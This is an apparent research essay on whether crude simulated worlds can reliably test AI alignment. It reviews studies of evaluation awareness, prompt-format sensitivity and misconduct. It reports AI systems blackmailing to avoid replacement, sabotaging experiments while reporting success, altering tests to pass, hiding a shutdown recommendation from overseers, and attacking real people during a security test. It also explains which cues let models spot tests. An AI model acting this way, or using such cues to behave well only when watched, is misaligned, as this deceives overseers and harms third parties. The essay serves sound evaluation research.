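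Across all six games, the 15 models made the choice with the highest total benefit 61 per cent of the time. The researchers then added the payoffs to the stories as numbers between −10 and 10. The stories already described in words how good each outcome was for each side, so the numbers added little that mattered to the decision. Yet across the 14 models tested both ways, the share of choices with the highest total benefit fell by 10.6 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which both sides suffer badly if neither gives way.

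Results varied widely around the average. The GPT-5 family, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed, and Grok 4.1 Fast rose.

When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option in about 91 per cent of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. With the stories, they cooperated in 47 per cent. A developer who tested only the bare games would therefore have thought much worse of the models than one who used the stories.

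The bare games may have been a poor test of morals, though. Nobody suffers when a player in an abstract game loses points, so a considerate person might also play to win. The stories added a reason to cooperate. The result therefore shows that a test world has to make clear what is at stake for others, which is part of task fidelity, but not that it needs realistic scenery.

Some other changes had no moral content. In games where the two players had to choose the same option, models succeeded about 85 per cent of the time when the options came in a fixed order, but their success rate fell by an average of 10.5 points when the order was random. Many had apparently relied on choosing the first option.

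Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, found an even larger effect from layout. Two copies of a model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both received a description of their character, a strategic player who wants a high payoff, either as plain prose, as a bulleted list or as a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the prose version and 23.0 per cent with the list. The researchers also changed the wording of the game and the format in which the model received its memory of earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points:

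| Model | Layout of the character | Wording of the game | Format of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0 |

Chance could explain Gemini's results for wording and all the memory results except GPT-5.2's. In the first three models, the effects of layout are far too large to be due to chance.

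Switching from prose to the list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points when it played against simple programs with fixed strategies, and by 75 points when it played against another copy of itself. One player's refusal to cooperate gives the other a reason to refuse in the next round. Claude and Gemini also changed more when they played against copies of themselves, while DeepSeek changed slightly less. In a village of AI characters, a small difference in how designers describe the characters could therefore cause a large difference in how the village behaves.

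A model that is sensitive in one simulation may be stable in another, so developers can't assume that a single sensitivity check applies to every test world. Ye and colleagues simulated a social network of 100 users and measured how strongly users interacted with people who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. Writing the users' descriptions as prose instead of bullets changed this score by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 but only 0.002 for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been the most sensitive model in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

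In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, the same team (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should match the strength of their claims to the range of changes they have tried. An exploratory study needs only modest checks, while a prediction of a policy's effects needs the most. A decision to release an AI because it behaved well in a simulated village would need as much checking as a policy prediction.

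### Models that cooperated in both kinds of world

Some models do seem to behave consistently. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a game with almost no scenery. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. If all seven joined the same group, a player got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token contributed, so a selfish player would give nothing. The prompts didn't suggest any goal or standard of behaviour.

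Llama 3.3 70B still contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7. The researchers recorded no free riding, which they defined as giving five tokens or fewer, by either model. Both also cooperated in most of Cobben and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma stories, and adding numbers to the stories hardly affected either model. But o1-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, contributed 5.4 tokens and was a free rider 69 per cent of the time.

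The second premise may therefore be roughly true of some models and false of others, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different games. Players in the token game could also join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another, which gave even a selfish player some reason to contribute.

### Irrelevant detail and misconduct

The studies of games measure cooperation, which isn't the same as doing what an owner wants. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a large study from the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to measuring the latter. It tested 23 language models in simulated office work where they had opportunities for "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that people would disapprove of. In one setting, the model chose which messages a chief executive should see, and hiding a message that recommended shutting the model down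 counted as misconduct.

The researchers built 11 such settings, independently varied 12 of their features, and collected 628,653 samples. Six features were "strategic" because they affected what the model might gain from misconduct. These included a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and human review of its actions. The other six included instructions to behave well, the date, and the amount of irrelevant material.

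For each feature, the researchers estimated the change in the odds of misconduct. The odds are the chance that misconduct happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Doubling them raises a rate of 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, and a rate of 33 per cent to about 50 per cent. Using odds makes it possible to compare models that misbehave often with models that rarely do.

Irrelevant material is the feature closest to how rich a world is. A simulated office with many unrelated emails has more of it than a bare village. Irrelevant material increased misconduct in Anthropic's models and decreased it in Meta's, while Google's models hardly changed and OpenAI's gave mixed results. A test in a plain world could therefore make one company's model look safer than it is and another's look more dangerous, so developers can't apply the same correction to every model.

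The features of the task had larger and more consistent effects. Giving the model a goal, or making its goal conflict with people's wishes, increased misconduct in 92 per cent of the cases where either change had a clear effect. Instructions to avoid misconduct or to consult people also made a large difference. This gives the second premise some support, because the models responded more predictably to what was at stake and what people had asked for than to the background.

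Overall, strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the variation in misconduct. But the non-strategic features include direct instructions about how to behave, which a well-behaved model ought to follow, so this doesn't mean that scenery accounts for half of a model's behaviour.

The settings were also far from typical office work. The researchers usually saw no misconduct in the first versions, so they modified the settings until some appeared. Some of the behavior they counted as misconduct was mild. In one setting, a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the newest Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending it. This broke the instruction, but a careful human assistant might have done the same. Some models also said they were being tested, which makes it less certain that the results apply to real use.

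### Varying the worlds on purpose

Supporters of simple worlds can accept these results and still defend the method. If conduct sometimes depends on irrelevant features, designers can vary those features widely and check whether conduct stays the same. This is domain randomisation applied to behaviour, and it requires a range of worlds wide enough to include ours.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, a LessWrong post about AI built on neural networks, suggests training on more kinds of decisions, such as whether to escape human control or how to use great power, and placing each decision in more contexts. CoinRun shows why both are necessary. Adding thousands of new landscapes did not separate the coin from the end of the level, but moving a few coins did. The post also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

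To test consistency, designers could place the same decision in several worlds. Suppose that a bakery owner tells the agent to keep the last loaf for her mother, and a customer then offers ten times the normal price. As a control, the owner in other episodes tells the agent to sell to the highest bidder. The control is necessary because an agent that never sells the loaf would look perfectly obedient in the first version. Invented results might look like this:

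| World | Sells the loaf after being told to keep it | Sells the loaf after being told to sell it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocky village | 1% | 98% |
| Text adventure | 1% | 99% |
| Space station | 2% | 97% |
| Ordering software | 9% | 98% |

The agent clearly responds to the owner's wishes in all four worlds. But it disobeys nine times as often in the ordering software as in the village, and the software is probably the closest to how a real bakery would use the agent. Averaging the four worlds would give a disobedience rate of about 3 per cent and hide the high rate in the software, so designers should examine the worst world separately.

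Moderate differences in conduct between the two worlds are cheap to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a disobedience rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, designers need about 2,300 episodes in each world, which cost about $16,000 per world at the earlier price of $7 per episode. Comparing rates of rare misconduct is much more expensive. Distinguishing one failure in 10,000 episodes from two in 10,000 takes about 235,000 episodes in each world, at about $1.6 million per world.

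Designers also need to keep some worlds out of training. If they train an agent in all four until its behaviour matches, the match is no longer evidence that the agent will behave the same way in a fifth. New levels of a familiar game aren't enough, because every CoinRun level the agents trained on shared the same misleading feature. The held-back worlds should differ in kind from the training worlds, including in who gives the orders and how the agent can recognise whoever gives them.

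An agent could also ask for help when its training leaves the goal unclear. Armstrong and colleagues tried a version of this in CoinRun with their method, ACE. The agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, but received no reward. The method then produced two possible goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals, it got the coin in 65.42 per cent.

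The improvement came from observing levels where the two goals were no longer the same. An agent that leaves a simbox would likewise have to notice that an order could now mean two different things in the real world, and ask before acting. The 2023 post calls for an AI that asks for permission, and designers could have it practise this in a simple village by giving it ambiguous orders.

Test worlds can vary widely, but all of them are tests. If an agent behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, changing how those worlds look won't reveal that it behaves worse in the real one.

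## Does an AI notice that its world is artificial, and does that spoil the test?

The sixth premise of the 2023 post is that the agent does not know it is in a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, or its stated belief that it is. Whether a crude world reveals the test depends mainly on what the agent has already learned. An agent that has only ever lived in a blocky village has no other world to compare it with, but a model trained on the internet has read about Minecraft, AI safety tests and quite possibly the 2023 post.

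### Agents that know no other world

Cannell argues that agents raised in a simbox would be worse at recognising a simulation than we would be. We can imagine being simulated because we have computers and games, but his agents would lack that idea. Blocks and flat colours would look normal to them, so crude graphics would not reveal the simulation. A photorealistic world built from scans of real rooms might even be riskier, because the scans could include clues such as a light switch.

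Cannell doesn't expect intelligence to change this much, because a mind can work only with what it has had the chance to learn. He suggests that if the mathematician John von Neumann had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, he might at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato, and more probably a farmer. This is a good reason to think that such an agent wouldn't hack its way out of the simulator, but a weaker reason to think that it would suspect nothing. Plato had no computers, yet he wrote about prisoners who mistake shadows on a cave wall for the real world.

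An agent can also believe its life is a test without any notion of a simulation. Cannell considers this the bigger problem, because belief in an afterlife with some form of judgement has arisen repeatedly in human history. He shares the concern raised in the 2023 post that such agents would behave well only because they expect to be judged. Developers could inspect their minds for this motive, but he thinks doing so for every important decision may take too many resources.

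He proposes designing the agents' religions along with the landscape. Ideally the agents would be atheists, but he regards atheism as rare and late in human history. Failing that, their gods should judge them by rules that have little to do with altruism. He gives the example of the Aztecs, who believed that warriors killed in battle and women who died in childbirth went to accompany the sun. Agents with this kind of belief would gain nothing in the afterlife by pretending to care about their neighbours. But intelligent agents may not keep the religion they start with, and a test that runs for many generations gives them time to invent another.

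### Rules that suggest a designer

The world's rules might encourage such beliefs. As far as physicists can tell, our world runs on a small number of general laws, and the behaviour of wood, water and bread follows from them. Minecraft's rules don't follow from anything simpler. When a player chops through a tree trunk, the top of the tree stays in the air, although sand falls. A cake always takes three buckets of milk. A curious agent could collect thousands of such facts without finding a reason for any of them, and the simplest explanation would then be that somebody chose them. It would also find nothing in its world that could have produced a mind like its own.

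This argument is speculative. An agent that has never seen elegant physics may not expect any, and people lived with unexplained regularities for most of history. But people often attributed those regularities to gods, which is the belief Cannell wants to avoid. The risk probably also grows with the agent's ability, and the 2023 post's test matters only once the agent is more capable than everyone around it. Bugs would make the world look even more contrived.

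### The price of ignorance

Keeping an agent ignorant also means giving up the cheapest source of training data, which is text that people have already written. Language models commonly train on more than 10 trillion tokens of it. Having GPT-6.2 Astra write 10 trillion tokens for the 2023 post's new library would cost $400 million at the earlier price of $40 per million. A cheaper model could do it for much less, but it would have learned from our internet, so somebody would have to check its writing for traces of our world. Ten trillion tokens is roughly 500 billion sentences, so if the checkers let through one revealing sentence per 100 million, the library would still contain 5,000 of them.

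A sealed civilisation could instead write its own books, but developers would have to simulate a whole society of agents for a long time before they had enough text to train a single agent.

Cannell expects to avoid most of this, because his agents would learn mainly by living in the world, as children do. He estimates that simboxes would then add only about one training run, because developers would need many experimental runs anyway. This depends on whether an agent can become generally intelligent without reading trillions of words. People can, but the leading AI systems have all started from huge amounts of human text. Until somebody builds a capable agent this way, the argument for raising agents in ignorance doesn't apply to the systems that companies release.

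### Models that already know Minecraft

A pre-trained model would recognise Minecraft at once, but it wouldn't necessarily suspect a test, because people also ask AI systems to play the game with them in ordinary use. Believing that its world is artificial and believing that it is being evaluated can have opposite effects on a model's behaviour. A model that thinks the villagers are only code may see no harm in robbing them, but it has a reason not to if it thinks developers are watching to see whether it does.

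Suspicion distorts a test result only under certain conditions, which a short calculation makes clear. Let *t* be the share of test episodes that the agent takes for a test, and *d* the share of real episodes that it wrongly takes for a test. Let *m*(test) and *m*(real) be its rates of misconduct when it believes one or the other. Then

measured rate = *t* × *m*(test) + (1 − *t*) × *m*(real)

rate in deployment = *d* × *m*(test) + (1 − *d*) × *m*(real)

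and the rate in deployment exceeds the measured rate by

(*t* − *d*) × (*m*(real) − *m*(test)).

The error is zero if the agent is equally suspicious in tests and in real use, or if its beliefs don't affect its behavior. Researchers have studied both possibilities.

### How well models can tell

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in suspicion most systematically, in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess an AI. The transcript's score was the share of "test" answers.

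The researchers summarised the scores by a quantity called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Here is a small invented example:

| Transcript | Really a test? | "Test" answers | Score |
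|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| B | Yes | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| C | Yes | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| D | No | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| E | No | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |

Three tests and two real transcripts make six pairs. The test has the higher score in every pair except C and D, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Asking a model whether it is looking at a test may make it more suspicious of every transcript. AUROC partly corrects for this because it depends only on how the scores rank, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction fails if the question raises suspicion more for some transcripts than for others.

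The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newer models scored higher, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI. Part of Anthropic's rise may be due to size, since it runs from Haiku, a small model, to Opus, a large one. All 12 models are now several releases old, so current ones can probably do better.

Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without being asked, provided that the models answer honestly. What models write in their reasoning gives a lower limit, because they may notice a test without mentioning it. The results also depend on which AI's transcripts the researchers use. Every model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which AI was in the transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real conversations.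 Most of the test transcripts were chats or short questions, so the figures don't show how easily a model would recognise a test in a game.

An agent that distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.89 would still struggle to misbehave only in real use. Suppose it misbehaves whenever it believes it is in the real world, and mistakes one test episode in 1,000 for real use. In a million test episodes, it would misbehave about 1,000 times. To pass, it would have to recognise nearly every test, or misbehave only when it was extremely confident that it was in real use and so miss many real opportunities. Being able to run so many trials is a real advantage, but only if the agent's mistakes are spread across episodes. If all million take place in the same Minecraft village and the agent has recognised the village as a test, it will be right every time.

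### Clues in the task and clues in the surroundings

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) distinguishes two kinds of cues that can make a model suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven cues come from a poor simulation, such as a tool that returns implausible output or a simulated user who doesn't write like a real one. Task-driven cues come from what the model has to do. If a simulated colleague leaves the password to the safety controls in plain view and says he is going to lunch, the situation looks like a test even if the rest of the simulation is realistic.

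Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They started from Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one language model invents the users and tool replies that another model encounters. They added the instructions and tools of a real programming assistant, Claude Code. To find out which kind of cue remained, they did the following:

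1. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for their work.
2. They had a language model summarise the task in each record.
3. They ran the same tasks again in their simulation.
4. They showed models a real record and a simulated one, and asked which was more likely to be a test.

The tasks were ordinary in both cases, so only the surroundings could reveal the simulation. Most models did worse than chance (50 per cent), and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But when the researchers replaced the ordinary tasks with opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model they tried identified the simulation more reliably. The models' explanations often mentioned how sensitive and high-stakes the situation was.

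The models sabotaged nothing in any of these scenarios. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the scenarios as tests could have behaved better for that reason. UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither spontaneously attempted sabotage. Again, the institute could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the models' behaviour.

An earlier paper, *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*, describes attempts to disguise test scenarios in which a model can switch off its own monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as the judge, initially put the probability that they were tests at 90 to 98 per cent. Its most common reasons were a direct contradiction between the model's original instructions and later ones (97 per cent of cases) and threats to the AI (89 per cent). Making the text longer, less formal and full of typing mistakes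 lowered the probability only to between 80 and 90 per cent. According to the paper, the judge stopped seeing a test when the rewriting was allowed to remove the conflict, but this also removed what the scenario was meant to test.

The conflict would be just as easy for a pre-trained model to notice in a simulated village. The contradictory orders and threats planned in the 2023 post would look familiar in Minecraft, a photorealistic bakery or plain text, so better graphics wouldn't remove the strongest clues that the world is artificial.

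Souly and colleagues note, however, that some real situations are dramatic too, and a model may also mistake those for tests. If it is equally suspicious of tests and of dramatic real situations, *t* equals *d* in the calculation above and the test remains a fair sample of its conduct. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently classified real programming sessions as tests, and was especially suspicious of real conversations in which users had asked for something harmful.

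### What happened when tests became more realistic

If awareness strongly affects conduct, hiding the test better should change the results. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) describes two ways to do this. A second model checked each message before it reached the model under test and sent implausible ones back for rewriting. Researchers also revised the scenarios by hand, adding names, places and background so that Petri had less to invent. Across Anthropic's Claude models, the median drop in stated awareness was 47.3 per cent. The drop is relative, so a model that had mentioned a test in 40 per cent of runs would now do so in about 21 per cent.

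Most models misbehaved about as often after the changes as before. The exception was "unprompted initiative", drastic actions that nobody had asked for, which several models now took less often. The transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities for misconduct, which the researchers had made less obvious by placing them later in the conversation and surrounding them with everyday material.

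A more realistic test can make a model look safer if the added detail hides the temptation from it. Suppose a bakery owner leaves the cash box open, but the agent can learn this only by reading through 200 messages about flour. If the agent takes nothing, graders need to know whether it knew the box was open. Plain worlds have an advantage because they give the agent less to overlook.

Kissane and colleagues improved realism more, with similar results. They gave Petri real system instructions, tool descriptions and program code to imitate, then asked a judge to tell its transcripts from real ones. The judge mistook the simulated transcript for the real one in 32.8 per cent of comparisons, up from 4.6 per cent. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The tasks were impossible programming jobs in which a model could cheat by altering the tests, and Claude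 Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate as before. The researchers point out that models might change their behaviour only once they are almost certain which situation they are in.

The same changes helped much less in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown. The original transcripts almost never passed for real. Rewriting the scenario raised the rate to 15.0 per cent, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3 per cent. Here too, the task was a bigger obstacle to realism than the surroundings.

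### Which way awareness biases the results

The best-known evidence that awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour comes from Anthropic's 2025 blackmail experiment, in which a model could stop its replacement by threatening to reveal an executive's affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it wrote that it was in a test.

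With these rates, the calculation above gives a large error if a model believes it is being tested in 90 per cent of test episodes but only 10 per cent of similar real ones. The measured rate of blackmail would be 11.4 per cent, while the rate in deployment would be 50.2 per cent. However, the model sorted the runs into the two groups itself, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Something in its reasoning could have led it both to suspect a test and to reject blackmail.

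Other models don't show the same pattern. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the model had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, for example by replacing the data with zeros and reporting success. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned that this might be a test, and in 4 of the 8 where it didn't. This is too few runs to detect a modest difference, but a gap as large as the one in the blackmail experiment would probably have been visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro also voiced suspicion more often than any other model, which is the opposite of what one would expect if suspicion always produced good behaviour.

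In a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 seemed to behave worse because it believed its targets were simulated. It had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. It had described the people it was attacking as "personas".

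Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that evidence that the target was real did not stop Mythos 5 from attacking. AISI replayed the situation in October, this time with simulated tools, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person on the real internet. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run the researchers observed. When asked separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Even when its notes contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

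The model's statements about simulated people therefore look more like excuses than reasons. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI assistant that the project's owner must be an AI, although many human programmers have such files. Among the models that attacked, only 11 to 57 per cent of each model's attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people. In the other runs, a belief about what is real couldn't have done much to restrain the model, because the model didn't consider it.

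In the same replay, however, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, did not attack at all. The researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that they were testing its alignment. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. Together with the blackmail experiment, this suggests that models tend to behave better when they suspect their conduct is being tested, but can excuse misconduct by deciding that nobody real is affected. A single measure of "awareness" would combine these two beliefs, so developers may not know whether awareness has made a model look better or worse than it is.

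### Telling the agent that it is a test

If disguising a test is so difficult, developers could run an openly artificial one instead. The agent would know that it was in a game and that people would study how it played. For some purposes, this loses very little. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, for example, had no concept of a test, so there was nothing to hide from them. An open test can also show whether an agent can work out what a player wants, unless it deliberately plays badly.

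Misconduct in such a test is harder to interpret, because an agent that burns down an empty digital village may correctly believe that it is harming no one. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence, even when the model says it is in a simulation. One reason is that models sometimes say this in real use, so an agent that misbehaves whenever it believes its world is fake will sometimes misbehave in the real one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

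Designers can remove much of the ambiguity by having real people make requests in the simulated world. If a human player in Minecraft asks the agent not to dig up her garden and the agent digs it up anyway, it has ignored a real person, even if it knows the garden is simulated, so designers don't need to deceive it. This approach works only if the player actually cares about the request and the agent knows that a person made it. It also leaves out high stakes, since no player can truthfully say that losing the garden would ruin her life.

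An open test can't measure whether an agent would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching. An agent that leaves the garden alone may do so because it respects the player or because it knows that the developers will read the transcript. A second test in which the agent believes that nobody is checking could help to distinguish these motives, but it would bring back the disguise that the open test was meant to avoid.

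## Which conclusions can a low-fidelity test support?

Psychologists argued about artificial test worlds long before AI researchers did, because a laboratory is also a crude imitation of life. Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) replied to critics who dismissed experiments as unrealistic. Mook argued that many experimenters aren't trying to predict everyday behaviour from laboratory results. They may want to show that something can happen, even if it rarely does, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory.

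One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys in the 1950s. Harlow took the monkeys from their mothers and gave them two artificial ones, one of bare wire and one covered in cloth. A leading theory held that infants become attached to whoever feeds them, so a monkey that got its milk from the wire mother should have clung to her, but it clung to the cloth one. Monkeys in the wild don't have wire mothers, but the theory still made a prediction for this situation, and it was wrong.

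This defence doesn't cover estimates of how often something happens. Nobody could use Harlow's cages to work out how many hours a day wild monkeys cling to their mothers. For that, both the animals and the setting would have to resemble those in the wild.

An experiment can also be realistic in one sense and not in another. *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) explains a distinction that Elliot Aronson and Merrill Carlsmith drew in 1968. Mundane realism is how closely events in an experiment resemble those in everyday life. Experimental realism is how far the experiment involves participants and makes them take it seriously. In the Cyberball experiment, for example, a participant plays catch on a screen with two other players, who soon throw the ball only to each other. A computer program controls the other players and the game looks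 nothing like ordinary life, but most people find the exclusion very unpleasant.

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments show how a change of setting can affect one conclusion more than another. An experimenter ordered participants to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. At Yale University, 26 of 40 people (65 per cent) continued to the highest voltage. When Milgram moved the experiment to a shabby office in an industrial town, under the name of an invented research firm, 19 of 40 (47.5 per cent) did so. The finding that ordinary people can obey such orders held in both places. The rate was lower in the office, although with so few people the difference could be chance.

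### Training doctors and pilots

Medical schools and airlines have tested whether realism is worth its price, mostly for training. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, reviewed 24 studies that compared elaborate medical simulators with cheap ones. The learners practised listening to sounds inside the body, surgical techniques, or complex tasks such as resuscitation. Both kinds of simulator were better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the elaborate ones, and the average differences were 1 to 2 per cent.

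Hamstra, Brydges and colleagues (2014), in *Reconsidering fidelity in simulation-based training*, recommended that medical educators replace the word "fidelity" with "physical resemblance" and "functional task alignment", and concentrate on the second. A learner can practise stitches on foam that looks nothing like a patient if the needle behaves much as it would in skin. But the learner already knows what a patient is. A pre-trained model has some such knowledge, but an agent raised in a simbox would not, so these results are weaker support for using low-fidelity worlds with simbox agents.

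Airline pilots train in simulators that stand on moving platforms. In *Flight Simulator Motion Literature Pertinent to Airline-Pilot Recurrent Training and Evaluation* (2011), Bürki-Cohen, Sparko and Bellman reviewed the evidence on whether the motion is necessary. The review includes four studies from their own research centre. In each study, one group of pilots trained with full motion. The other group trained without it in the first three studies and with moving seats in the fourth. All the pilots then took a test with full motion. Training with full motion generally gave no benefit large enough to matter in practice.

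The review also reports a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by de Winter, Dodou and Mulder. It covered 24 studies and measured the benefit of training with motion by *d*, the difference between the groups' average results in standard deviations. Researchers usually call a *d* above 0.8 large. The rows group the same studies in different ways:

| Studies of | Benefit of motion (*d*) |
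|---|---|
| Experienced pilots | −0.01 |
| Manoeuvres that the pilot starts | 0.07 |
| Sudden disturbances, such as an engine failure | 0.84 |
| Helicopter tasks | 0.86 |
| Pilots whose final test was in a real aircraft | 0.10 |
| Pilots whose final test was in a simulator with the same motion | 1.19 |

Motion helped pilots most when it gave them useful information, such as that an outside force had just pushed the aircraft. The last two rows suggest that a benefit seen in the simulator can largely disappear in the air, although the studies also differed in their tasks and equipment. Developers who train and test agents in the same village could similarly mistake a benefit limited to that village for a general one.

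More realistic training can make people worse at some tasks. In *Transfer of Training on the Vertical Motion Simulator*, Zaal, Schroeder and Chung trained 61 pilots at four levels of motion, from none to the full range of the world's largest flight simulator. They then tested all the pilots with the full range. Pilots who trained with a lot of motion recovered better from a high-altitude stall. But after an engine failure, pilots who trained without motion reacted faster with the pedals than those who trained with the full range. The researchers suggest that training without motion taught pilots to make better use of what they could see.

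A result from the first of the four earlier studies is more relevant to testing. Before any training, airline captains who flew with the simulator's motion on kept the aircraft steadier during an aborted take-off than those who flew with it off. The difference disappeared when both groups flew with motion. The missing motion had therefore lowered the second group's scores without changing their skill. A crude village could lower an agent's score in the same way.

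Designers also can't rely on how real a simulator feels. Bürki-Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots reported feeling motion 86 per cent of the time when the simulator wasn't moving sideways, rolling or turning.

### From the laboratory to the field

The broadest comparison of artificial and natural settings comes from psychology. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) drew 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses. Each pair consisted of the same effect measured under less and more realistic conditions, usually in the laboratory and in the field. With one outlier excluded, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.71, but 30 of 215 effects (14 per cent) went in the opposite direction in the field.

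| Laboratory effects | Correlation with field effects | Reversed in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace psychology | 0.89 | 2.8% |
| Social psychology | 0.53 | 26.3% |
| Large effects, all fields | 0.83 | 2.6% |
| Medium effects, all fields | 0.56 | 6.1% |
| Small effects, all fields | 0.47 | 22.7% |

Social psychologists study more small effects, but that explains only part of the difference between the two fields. Workplace psychology also did better among medium effects alone (0.84 against 0.57).

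Mitchell suggests another reason in the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. Workplace researchers try to reproduce field conditions in the laboratory, while social psychologists try to produce the thoughts and feelings of the real situation by other means, as Cyberball does. If he is right, mundane realism matters more than the Cyberball example suggests. But the two groups also study different topics, so comparing them can't settle whether he is right. Mitchell advises judging external validity "finding by finding, setting by setting".

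### What a scale model has to match

Engineers who test model aircraft in wind tunnels don't have to proceed finding by finding, because they have a theory of what matters. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Similarity in Wind Tunnel Testing*, in many applications the lift and drag coefficients of a given shape depend on only three numbers:

- the angle at which the wing meets the air
- the Mach number, which is the speed divided by the speed of sound
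- the Reynolds number, ρ*VL*/μ, where ρ is the density of the air, *V* the speed, *L* the length of the wing from front to back and μ the air's viscosity, or stickiness.

If a model has the right shape and all three numbers match, its coefficients will match those of the real aircraft.

A light aircraft whose wing measures 1.6 metres from front to back has a Reynolds number of about 6.4 million when it flies at 60 metres per second. A quarter-size model at the same speed has a Reynolds number of 1.6 million, because *L* is a quarter as large. Engineers can best make up for this by keeping the speed and making the air four times as dense, which at a constant temperature takes four times the pressure. Running the tunnel four times as fast would also restore the Reynolds number, but it would raise the Mach number from 0.18 to 0.71, and air behaves differently at such speeds.

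The model's colour appears nowhere in the theory, so copying the airline's livery would add nothing. But paint rough enough to disturb the flow can matter, so "appearance" is too broad a category to dismiss. Engineers also can't always match everything. Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* explains that in high-speed tests they usually match the Mach number and correct for the wrong Reynolds number afterwards, because they know from long experience how the Reynolds number affects the result.

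There is no comparable formula for obedience. We can guess that an agent's conduct depends on what it has been told, what it stands to gain and whether anyone is watching. But in the experiments on framing, turning a paragraph into a bulleted list could change a model's choices drastically, and no existing theory of obedience would have predicted that a test must match such formatting.

### Asking a model and observing an agent

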